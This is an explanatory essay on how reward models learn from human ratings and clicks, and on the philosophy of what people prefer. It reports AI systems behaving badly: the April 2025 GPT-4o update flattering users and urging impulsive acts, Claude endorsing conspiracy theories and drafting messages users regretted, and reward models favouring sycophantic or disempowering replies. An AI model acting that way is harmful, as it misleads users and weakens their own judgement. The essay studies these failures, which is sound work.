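Rewards for progress do not always have this effect. Potential shaping, for example, subtracts the reward for a promising state when the agent leaves it. A function that scores each step by minus its regret works similarly. It would give the musician's assistant about −2 for a second day of rehearsal, because the assistant could have moved on to the concert. Marklund and colleagues cite a proof by Knox and others that these scores preserve the best policies if they are exact. But in experiments with approximate scores, agents did poorly in a set of tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

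### What raters think the agent can do

Even a rater who looks ahead may not expect the agent to do the best thing next, like the person who doesn't trust a self-driving car on the cliff road. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether changing people's beliefs about a car would change their comparisons. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster clip and one more cautious clip.

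People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. This effect is small by the usual standards, though it was statistically significant with 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident about, so the result may not hold for more hesitant raters.

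The video presumably didn't change what anyone wanted from a journey. But a reward model fitted to the comparisons would score caution higher for people who had seen the crash, and would still do so after engineers fixed the car.

Dandekar and colleagues also used a simulation to test how much raters' wrong beliefs about an agent matter. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs and moved at random in a fixed proportion of its steps, while simulated raters assumed a proportion that could be wrong. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.9 on average when raters knew this, and 3.5 when they thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time earned −7.4 when raters knew this, and −8.5 when they thought it never did. The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents, but the one that moved at random 10% of the time did better when raters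 thought it never did. The researchers recommend showing raters typical recordings of the agent's current behaviour, and warn that developers could manipulate raters by choosing flattering ones.

### Who compares what

Chatbot users often write the prompt and then judge the replies to it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows how this can mislead a reward model. Medical experts are more likely to ask about specialised topics, and they get replies full of jargon, which they tend to like. A reward model fitted to their comparisons will score jargon highly for specialised questions, whoever asks them. When a patient asks one, the model will favour a reply that the patient can't understand. Expertise is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both which replies people see and which they pick.

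Similar trouble can arise when everyone wants the same thing, because good qualities tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took a public dataset of replies rated for both truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated comparisons using their own reward function, which gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and trained reward models on those comparisons. They then tested the models on new comparisons where the two qualities had the same correlation as in training, and on others where the correlation was negative.

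| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. The middle column barely changes, which means a test on familiar comparisons would hardly reveal the problem. If truthful replies nearly always follow instructions too, the reward model can predict choices well without learning how much each quality matters.

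Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a worse failure in a well-known dataset with two parts. In one part, people asked for help and judged which reply was more helpful. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful replies and judged which was more harmless. The researchers gave their reward models each rater's goal as an input, then tested whether the models could predict what a rater looking for helpfulness would prefer on the provocative prompts, and what a rater looking for harmlessness would prefer on the requests for help. When the goal had always matched the type of prompt in training, as it does in the original data, all three designs scored just below 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Including some mismatched examples in training helped, as did a design that discouraged the network from using the type of prompt as a clue to the goal. They conclude that better designs can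 help only to a limited extent without better data, and recommend assigning prompts to raters at random and asking raters for their reasons.

### One score for people who disagree

Most reward models give each reply a single score, without any information about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, study what this score means when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, including differences in taste or instructions and quirks of judgement. They prove that standard preference learning combines the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many alternatives each one beats, added up across everyone's lists.

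Suppose raters compare three replies to the founder with the weak business plan, one flattering, one balanced and one harsh. Of these raters, 60% prefer them in that order, and the other 40% put the balanced reply first, the harsh one second and the flattering one last. They compare every pair equally often and make no mistakes.

| Reply | Wins against flattering | Wins against balanced | Wins against harsh | Average |
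|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Harsh | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer the flattering reply to the balanced one, but the reward model scores the balanced reply highest because it has the higher average win rate across all comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put it about 0.3 above the flattering reply, which predicts that people will choose it over the flattering one 58% of the time, but only 40% do. If developers leave the harsh reply out of the data, the flattering reply gets the highest score. The model's ranking of the two replies therefore depends on which other replies the raters saw, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

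The result of a Borda count doesn't describe what any particular person prefers, though the method is a reasonable way to look for a compromise, and the balanced reply may well be the best one. The result can also miss how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters slightly like a joke, giving a reply with it a score 1 higher than a reply without it, while the other 30% find it deeply offensive and give the reply with it a score 10 lower. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks the joke 73% of the time and the second group almost never does. The joke therefore wins 51% of all comparisons and gets a slightly higher overall score, although people's own scores for it are 2.3 lower on average. That average assumes that we can compare strength of feeling between people, which is controversial, but few people would call the joke the better reply here.

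Hadfield-Menell points out in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* that raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the founder example, the 60% could pretend to like the harsh reply more than the balanced one. The balanced reply's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the flattering reply would come first. A reward model fitted to those answers would describe the raters' strategy.

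Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range would show developers that the joke divides people, but the range alone would not show who dislikes it or how to weigh that dislike against other people's amusement.

### What the base model contributes

All these errors come from the comparisons or from how developers interpret them. But developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that some of the reward model's scores come from the base model.

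They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the rest on Meta's Llama 3. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at how each model ranked possible answers. Half of the 54 versions of the question were about the best thing and half about the worst. Their word list came from psychologists who distinguish agency (the pursuit of individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") from communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends").

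When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as we would expect if the rankings reflect a consistent difference in values. The averages for the two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the authors call a medium effect. Both families favoured communion among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

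The models also differed on a second word list, for moral values. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern clearly reversed only for care, so this evidence is weaker.

These ten models also differ in size and training, but Christian and colleagues give good evidence that the base model is responsible. The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, yet the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". Each underlying language model shows the same tendency as its reward model in the probabilities it gives to words, even before developers tune it to follow instructions.

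The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function, using the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, much as Rafailov and colleagues do. They weighted it so that words neither model would use did not distort the result. The resulting function rewards whatever Llama is more likely to say than Gemma. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

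They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The difference in values was largest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the difference, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

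Even that was not always enough. A reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and still differed from both others after about 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues say more experiments are needed to find out.

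The results show how a reward model trained on good comparisons can predict preferences without describing them, although the models in the controlled experiments were small and one-word answers differ greatly from ordinary chatbot replies. When raters compare answers to everyday questions, they presumably reveal little about whether they think love is greater than freedom, so the base model's tendencies determine how the reward model ranks the two. If it scores "Freedom" above "Love", we therefore can't infer that the raters would. Developers could check by retraining on the same comparisons from a different base model. If the score changes, it doesn't come from the raters alone, but an unchanged score could still reflect a bias that both base models share.

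## How far do choices and ratings depart from what people want?

A reward model that predicted people's ratings perfectly could still mislead a developer, because people sometimes approve of a reply and later wish they had ignored it. Clicks and viewing time have the same weakness. To find out how far these signals depart from what people want, researchers compare them with other measures, such as what people say when asked, what they would pay or what they regret. Those measures can also be wrong, so a gap between two measures isn't enough to show which one to trust.

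### Tweets that hold people's attention

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

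Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. So their stated preferences slightly favored the algorithm overall, as engagement did, but modestly favored the chronological feed for political tweets.

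The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the tweets it chose made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. They expressed more hostility between political groups, and participants felt worse about their opponents after reading them.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

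A platform can choose from far more than twenty tweets, and the algorithm had already picked half of the twenty used here, so a real feed built on stated preferences might look different. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The evidence about time spent came from Twitter's experiments on other users, so the audit does not show the same person lingering on a tweet and then rejecting it.

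### Apps that users would rather did not exist

People can also choose something sensibly, with full self-control, and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) first asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The offers involved real money, and the procedure rewarded honest answers. TikTok users wanted $59 on average and Instagram users wanted $47. By the standard economic measure, 93% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users benefited from the app.

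The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the respondent's own. Now the average TikTok user would pay $28 for this, and the average Instagram user $10. By this measure, the app's existence did more harm than good for 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users. Students without accounts would pay even more to have others deactivate theirs.

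The two answers are consistent. If we take the averages at face value and count a month in which nobody uses TikTok as zero, then using it along with everyone else is worth about −$28, and being the only one without it is worth about −$87. The student who opens the app every day is choosing the better of her two options. She would prefer that nobody used TikTok, but her choices can't express that preference because no one user can switch it off for everybody. Darcy's choices are limited in the same way, since he never gets to choose between Elizabeth's acceptance and her rejection. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was a fear of missing out.

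Some students might have disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, and people still placed a positive value on those apps even when everyone would lose them. A more serious worry is that participants may not have believed the mass deactivation would happen, because it depended on the researchers recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely gave the app an even lower value, so disbelief probably made the result look weaker than it was. The published version, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), also finds that welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative once the effects on non-users are included.

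### Two selves and one stream of clicks

Some people use an app for longer than they want to, even when other people's choices don't affect them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these users to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

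They model such a person as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and benefits from each item until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer.

Suppose each item is worth v to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested, and a probability p that the impulsive self wants another. The reflective self therefore stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the chance of one unwanted item is p, the chance of a second is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). So, as long as the person opens the app at all:

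average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The unwanted items add to the first total and subtract from the second. The results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 are as follows.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none | none |

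As p rises from 0 to 0.8, the person views nearly twice as much but gets only a fifth as much benefit. Above 0.83, a visit would do more harm than good, so the reflective self, foreseeing this, stops opening the app. The company would see engagement grow steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no benefit.

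Longer visits can also mean that the person benefits more. If p stays at 0 and the reflective self's interest lasts longer, with q at about 0.89, the person again views nine items, but the benefit is 9 instead of 1. A company can't tell from session length which case it is seeing. More gripping content may also be more valuable. If raising p to 0.5 also made each item worth 2.4, the benefit would rise from 5 to 6 instead of falling to 4. A company that treated all engagement as harmful would therefore make mistakes too.

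The platform in this model wants to help its users and goes wrong only because it reads longer visits as a sign of satisfaction. Some engineers have tried to get around this problem by inferring satisfaction from behaviour. For example, *MTRec* (2025), a system for recommending videos, starts from the observation that people often click on things they don't enjoy, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a "mental reward" for each item. But the method assumes that users act to maximise their total mental reward, which rules out an impulsive self. The main evidence from real users is a 7% increase in viewing time over a week on a short-video platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that increase could come from better videos or from ones that are harder to stop watching.

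The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, an assumption that clicks cannot confirm. The next section discusses whether reflective wishes deserve this authority.

### The GPT-4o update

Users of an AI assistant can give more deliberate feedback than scrolling, such as pressing a thumbs-up button. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on such feedback. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

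According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

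This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The company did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, so we don't know how much of it the ratings caused. The lesson about testing is clearer, because users' ratings had helped to train the model and users' reactions then helped to persuade the company to release it. If people tend to approve of flattery, testing whether they approve of a model will not reveal that it has learned to flatter them.

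### Do people rate flattering replies higher?

Experiments suggest that choices and ratings do depart from what people want. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that did not.

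People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The effects on their judgement were larger in these experiments, and telling participants that a human had written the reply did not significantly change them. Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

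The higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of condemnation, though. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would want advice from a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say. The experiment had no neutral chatbot. The researchers say that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral comparison hard to arrange. The founder in the first section chose between flattery and frank advice, and we can't tell from this experiment how she would rate the two.

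It is also unclear whether the flattered participants got something they didn't want. Nobody asked them a month later whether they wished they had apologised. In the live conversations, the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The best evidence of a mistake is that people often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", about as often as they did the critical one. If they wanted an outside opinion and thought they were getting one, their high ratings rested on a false belief, as Romeo's choice did, though anyone who knowingly wanted comfort would not have made that mistake.

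### Ratings and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for later judgements in real conversations. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the team used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models without reading them directly. They searched for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things about the world, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it take decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one common pattern, users asked for a complete romantic message, sent it more or less as written and came back for the next one.

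Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds. The researchers also tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

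Some users later rejected replies they had accepted. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and often came back to say, without a researcher asking, that they regretted it. One wrote "it wasn't me", and another "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This evidence has gaps, however. The ratings and the regrets come from different parts of the study, so the people who regretted their messages may not be the ones who pressed thumbs-up. The researchers could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. People also mostly regret messages that go badly, so regret is partly a judgement of the outcome, as with the lottery ticket in the previous section. Someone who sent a similar message and got a warm answer would have had no reason to complain, even if the message was no closer to her own words. Sharma and colleagues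 also point out that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have proposed a mechanism that could explain how someone keeps choosing a thing that gives her little pleasure. They argue that the brain has one system that makes things attractive and another that makes them pleasant, and that the two usually work together but can act separately. They call the first "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered wish, and it depends heavily on the chemical dopamine. They call the second "liking", and it depends more on other chemicals, such as the brain's natural opioids, acting in a few small regions.

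Researchers measure how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would no longer feed themselves but still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation of part of the brain made rats eat much more without making them lick their lips more.

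In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge published a striking experiment on how quickly wanting can change.

 

Rats learned that the appearance of one metal lever meant a squirt of sugar water into the mouth, and that the appearance of another meant a squirt of brine as salty as the Dead Sea. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever, and backed away from the salt lever. Researchers then gave them injections that drained their bodies of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, even though they had not tasted the brine since the injections and had found it disgusting every time before.

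An animal that relied only on its memory of how good or bad each lever's results had been would have kept away. The rats seem to have combined their knowledge that this lever signalled salt with their present need for it, so wanting doesn't have to depend on remembered pleasure. For an observer who infers preferences from behaviour, this means that even a long and perfectly consistent record can fail to predict what an animal will pursue in a new state. A reward function could cover this case if it included the body's sodium level, but nothing in the earlier record would have shown that sodium mattered.

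Rats that are short of sodium lick their lips at salt that used to make them gape, so the new attraction in the experiment was a good guide to what the rats would enjoy. Addiction provides better evidence of a lasting split between wanting and liking. Berridge and Terry Robinson think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to cues such as the sight of a cigarette packet, so that craving grows even if the pleasure stays the same or fades. If this is true of the smoker who wants to quit, her purchases reveal a strong attraction but little about how much she enjoys smoking.

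Her resolve to quit is different again, because she could enjoy every cigarette and still want to stop for her health. Measuring her pleasure would not show what she wants on reflection. The studies of Twitter and TikTok did not measure dopamine or separate attraction from enjoyment, so they can't establish whether the same explanation applies to endless scrolling.

### Is desire a kind of reward?

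The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has built a theory of desire on this part of neuroscience. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he distinguishes three things that usually go with wanting something for its own sake. We are moved to get it, we are pleased when we do, and it acts as a reward. Schroeder takes reward to be the essential one, whereas most philosophers before him had chosen motivation or pleasure.

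Schroeder means reward in roughly the sense of reinforcement learning. Something is a reward for a creature if representing it, by perceiving it or thinking that it has happened, tends to set off a signal that changes how the creature is disposed to act and think. To desire something is to represent it as a reward in this sense, which doesn't require thinking about rewards. When a father who wants his daughter to be happy sees that she is, the sight contributes to the signal. Schroeder identifies the signal with dopamine release in humans. One attraction of the theory is that it allows for desires that don't move us to act. For example, someone may want a committee to decide in her favour without her interference, which she could do nothing to bring about.

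The salt experiment rules out a crude version of this view, in which a desire is just an effect of past rewards, because the rats pursued the lever before salt had ever rewarded them. Schroeder can accept this result, since his theory concerns what would set off the signal now, and losing sodium could have changed that at once. But the experiment measured what the rats approached, so to show that they desired salt in Schroeder's sense, we would also need evidence that the thought or taste of salt now had the right effect on learning.

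Berridge's interpretation of dopamine is a bigger challenge to Schroeder's account. If dopamine mainly makes things attractive rather than driving learning, the signal Schroeder identifies with reward looks more like motivation, which he considers a less basic aspect of desire. Many neuroscientists think dopamine does both, in which case we may not be able to tell from biology alone which role is essential to desire. Schroeder could also keep his definition and look for the learning signal elsewhere in the brain.

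Either way, Schroeder's theory implies that the smoker desires to smoke if the thought of smoking sets off the signal, even if she no longer enjoys it much. If the thought of being healthy also sets it off, she desires that too. The theory explains what both desires are, but an assistant deciding whether to order cigarettes would still have to choose between them.

### Are stated wishes any more accurate?

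Many of these studies treat what people say as a check on what they do. But people may misreport what they want, for example by claiming to want serious news because it sounds better than gossip, or they may not know what they want until someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of research on how preferences form, describes evidence that how a question is asked can shape the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also vary with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

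The objection is somewhat persuasive against the Twitter audit, which relied on a short question about each of about twenty tweets. But we would expect participants who only wanted to sound respectable to reject attacks on their political opponents, and the feeds built from their answers contained about as many of those attacks as the algorithm's feeds did. The objection is less persuasive against Bursztyn and colleagues, who tied real money to the answers. Their result also doesn't depend on statements being more accurate than choices, since a student can truthfully prefer using TikTok to being left out and also prefer that nobody used it.

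The contrast between words and choices is misleading for chatbots, because a thumbs-up is itself a statement of what someone thinks, as were the high ratings that participants gave the flattering chatbot. Such ratings may be unreliable because people give them straight away, before they have acted on the advice or heard another view. Replacing clicks with surveys could produce much the same errors if developers asked the questions just as early.

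Asking later would help in some cases, but someone has to decide when the person's judgement is good enough to count. Economists have proposed setting aside choices that people make while addicted, or correcting preferences for bias. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that each correction relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information. That seems right, and it applies to surveys as much as to clicks, but some measures are still better than others. When the smoker says she wants to quit, pays for a course and regrets each packet, three kinds of evidence agree, and they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

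Sometimes even a person's later judgement fails to reveal harm. Sharma and colleagues found another group of about 50 cases in which users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some appeared to have ended relationships or confronted people because of these beliefs. Most expressed no regret and went on believing the theories, so they might well have reported being satisfied if surveyed afterwards.

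## Ought an assistant to pursue what people prefer?

Suppose that all the problems of measurement went away, and a reward function ranked cigarettes, nicotine patches and everything else exactly as the smoker does. It may seem obvious what her assistant should do:

1. The reward function scores cigarettes above a nicotine patch.
2. The function represents her preferences exactly, so she prefers the cigarettes.
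3. So the assistant ought to order the cigarettes.

The third line doesn't follow, because the first two describe her ranking and the third is about what somebody else ought to do. The argument needs another premise, that an assistant ought to give people what they prefer, at least when this doesn't harm anyone else.

We could defend this premise by saying that getting what she prefers is good for her. Or we could say that we owe it to her to respect her preferences, even if satisfying them does her no good. These reasons can conflict. A surgeon may think that a patient who refuses an operation is making himself worse off, but that she has no right to operate without his consent.

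### Respecting the preferences people have

On the simplest view, people's actual preferences have authority because they are theirs. An adult is entitled to run her own life, and someone who overrules her for her own good needs a special reason. Thoma (2020), discussing the economist Robert Sugden's work, connects welfare economics with this kind of anti-paternalism and with humility about what other people's interests are. Developers of an assistant with millions of users seem to have especially good reason for humility, since they know much less about each user than a friend would.

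The best-known objection comes from the political theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and he never wanted them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what a person can get. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar worry about people who have learned to expect very little. A woman who grew up where women may not go to university might sincerely say she doesn't want to go. If satisfied preferences were all that mattered, we could help her equally well by opening the university to her or by making sure she never wanted to attend. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who make related claims that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience.

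But adapting to circumstances isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses a leg may come to care more about music than running, and it would be strange to tell her that her love of music doesn't count. A defender of actual preferences can also say that the injustice to the woman lies in her lack of options, and that an assistant that ignored her answer would be one more party making her decisions for her. The assistant could instead tell her about a scholarship abroad and see whether her answer changes. This seems the right way to treat her, but the argument for it relies on the idea that we owe people respect, and doesn't show that her life is going well because she has what she prefers.

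### What would a better-informed person want?

Another response is that an assistant should pursue informed preferences instead of actual ones. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Someone who reaches for a glass of poison because she thinks it is water doesn't truly prefer to drink it.

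The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea by asking what the informed person would want her actual self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. The distinction matters because her informed and actual selves have different needs. A founder who knew everything about her market would have no use for a consultant, but the actual founder might need one badly.

But to compare all the lives open to the founder, this adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and someone who knew all that might no longer share the founder's concerns. She might find the founder's ambitions childish, or pity the founder too much to give useful advice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also doubt that any real person could know that much. They note that Roderick Firth, who proposed a similar ideal in 1952,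 thought the ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

The natural reply is that the adviser could learn only what matters for the decision, such as the founder's chance of losing her savings, and that the founder could help decide which changes still leave the adviser recognisably her. This makes the view more plausible, but somebody must now judge what matters. There may also be several reasonable ways to inform a person, and they could lead to different advice.

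Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. They think the idea works when someone's preferences change because she has learned something, but not when her values change through drift, a deliberate effort or a new way of life. Someone who takes up the violin and comes to love it isn't correcting an earlier error, so we can't choose between her old and new preferences by asking which is better informed.

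### Preferences as evidence of what is good for people

Hausman and the philosopher Michael McPherson deny that satisfying a person's preferences, even well-informed ones, is what makes that person's life go well. People often prefer things for the sake of others, as Bonnie did when she kept her promise to babysit. Suppose you meet a stranger on a train and hope she will recover from an illness. If she recovers years later and you never hear of it, your preference is satisfied, but your own life seems no better.

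On Hausman and McPherson's view, preferences are only evidence of welfare. When people are thinking about their own interests and are fairly good judges of them, what they prefer is probably good for them. Otherwise the evidence is weaker, and *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* lists some of the conditions that Hausman thinks weaken it, including overconfidence, inattention and addiction. On this view, the smoker's assistant can treat her purchases much as a doctor treats a patient's report of pain, taking them seriously while recognizing that they could mislead.

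Hausman and McPherson argue that we don't need a philosophical theory of welfare to call something evidence of it, which answers the obvious objection that we must first know what welfare is. We all know that, other things being equal, it is bad for people to be ill, lonely or in debt, and this is enough to recognise many cases in which a preference is a poor guide. Their argument works less well for the hard choices people bring to an assistant, such as whether to leave a secure job for a more interesting one. Common knowledge about welfare won't settle that, and the person's own preference may be the best evidence available.

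The evidential view also explains why an assistant should be careful about influencing its users. If it talks a user into wanting a product, her wanting it is little evidence that the product is good for her. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws the same conclusion about purchases and engagement. It proposes that the more an AI system can shape what people want, the more we should require other evidence, such as whether they endorse the change in their preferences on reflection, whether they can reverse it, and how they fare on independent measures of well-being.

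### Welfare judgements without a hidden ranking

All these views have difficulty when a person's choices conflict. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for those sums. Everyone could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as much because somebody has just given it to you, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

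The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge a person's welfare in such cases without assuming that she ranks her options consistently. They describe each choice by the options and by its "ancillary conditions", features that affect the choice but that we don't consider relevant to welfare. If she picks one option over another whatever the ancillary conditions, we treat the first as better for her. If her choice depends on them, we make no judgement.

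Suppose one student would have valued the mug at one median or the other, depending on how the experimenters asked. In either case she would choose the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so we can say that the mug is better for her than $2 and worse than $10. Offered $5, she would keep a mug she already had but take the money if she didn't have one. The method therefore doesn't rank the mug against $5, much as a person with a preferential gap doesn't rank two options.

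The method's caution is also a weakness, because many choices depend on the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest discarding choices made in conditions that impair people's attention, handling of information or ability to do what they intend. But it isn't always clear which conditions do this. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. We could discard the afternoon choices because hunger clouds people's judgement, or just as reasonably discard the after-lunch choices because people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like.

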